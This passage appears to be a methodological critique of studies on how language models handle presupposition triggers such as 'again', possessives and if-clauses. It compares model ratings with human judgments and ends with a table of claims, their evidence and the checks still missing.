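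The two equal ratings aren't typical of GPT-5 either. Without background, its average rating rose from 5.83 for relevant if-clauses to 6.53 for irrelevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose less, from 6.60 to 6.93. Both changes were in the opposite direction from people's, but matched what linguists' examples would lead one to expect. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's. Qwen 2.5 7B's did, with a rank correlation of 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it. However, with background, Qwen's explanations met only 39% of the criteria on a checklist for good pragmatic reasoning, compared with 63% for GPT-5's.

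These results mean that a single entailment label is too coarse for the possessives in the March study, but they don't test the labels for "again". A better test would ask several dozen readers to choose one of the three labels for each pair, then compare the proportion choosing entailment with the model's probability for that label. This could change the assessment of the models on the originals and the context edits. It probably wouldn't improve their assessment on changed triggers, because few readers would infer from "she'll never select a book to read again" that Abigail has selected a winner.

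| Claim | Evidence | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree with people and not with theory | RoBERTa and DeBERTa answered entailment on all originals | Add CONFER's Types 1 to 3 and collect labels from many readers |
| Models miss changes in the content of the trigger phrase | Below 4% accuracy on "again" and mostly below 40% on possessives | Correct the doubtful labels and score the two kinds of edit separately |
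| Models rely on the trigger's position | Ratios did not change significantly when meaning changed | Move the trigger while keeping its meaning |
| RoBERTa relies on the trigger more than DeBERTa does | Ratios of 11 to 17 against less than 1 | Publish the IG settings and compare margins after replacing "his" with "a" |
| Fine-tuning taught models to link related contexts and "again" with neutral | RoBERTa and DeBERTa fell from above 80% to below 15% | Separate if-clauses that entail p from those that don't, and fine-tune without the suspected examples |
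| Attention shifts help to explain the errors on "again" | Shifts accompanied lower accuracy, with p < 0.08 for RoBERTa | Mark matching phrases, compare Llama's right and wrong answers, and patch the heads |
| GPT-5 relies on lexical cues and not on relevance | A rating of 6 for both wetsuit sentences | Replace "his wetsuit" and "her wetsuit" with "a wetsuit" |
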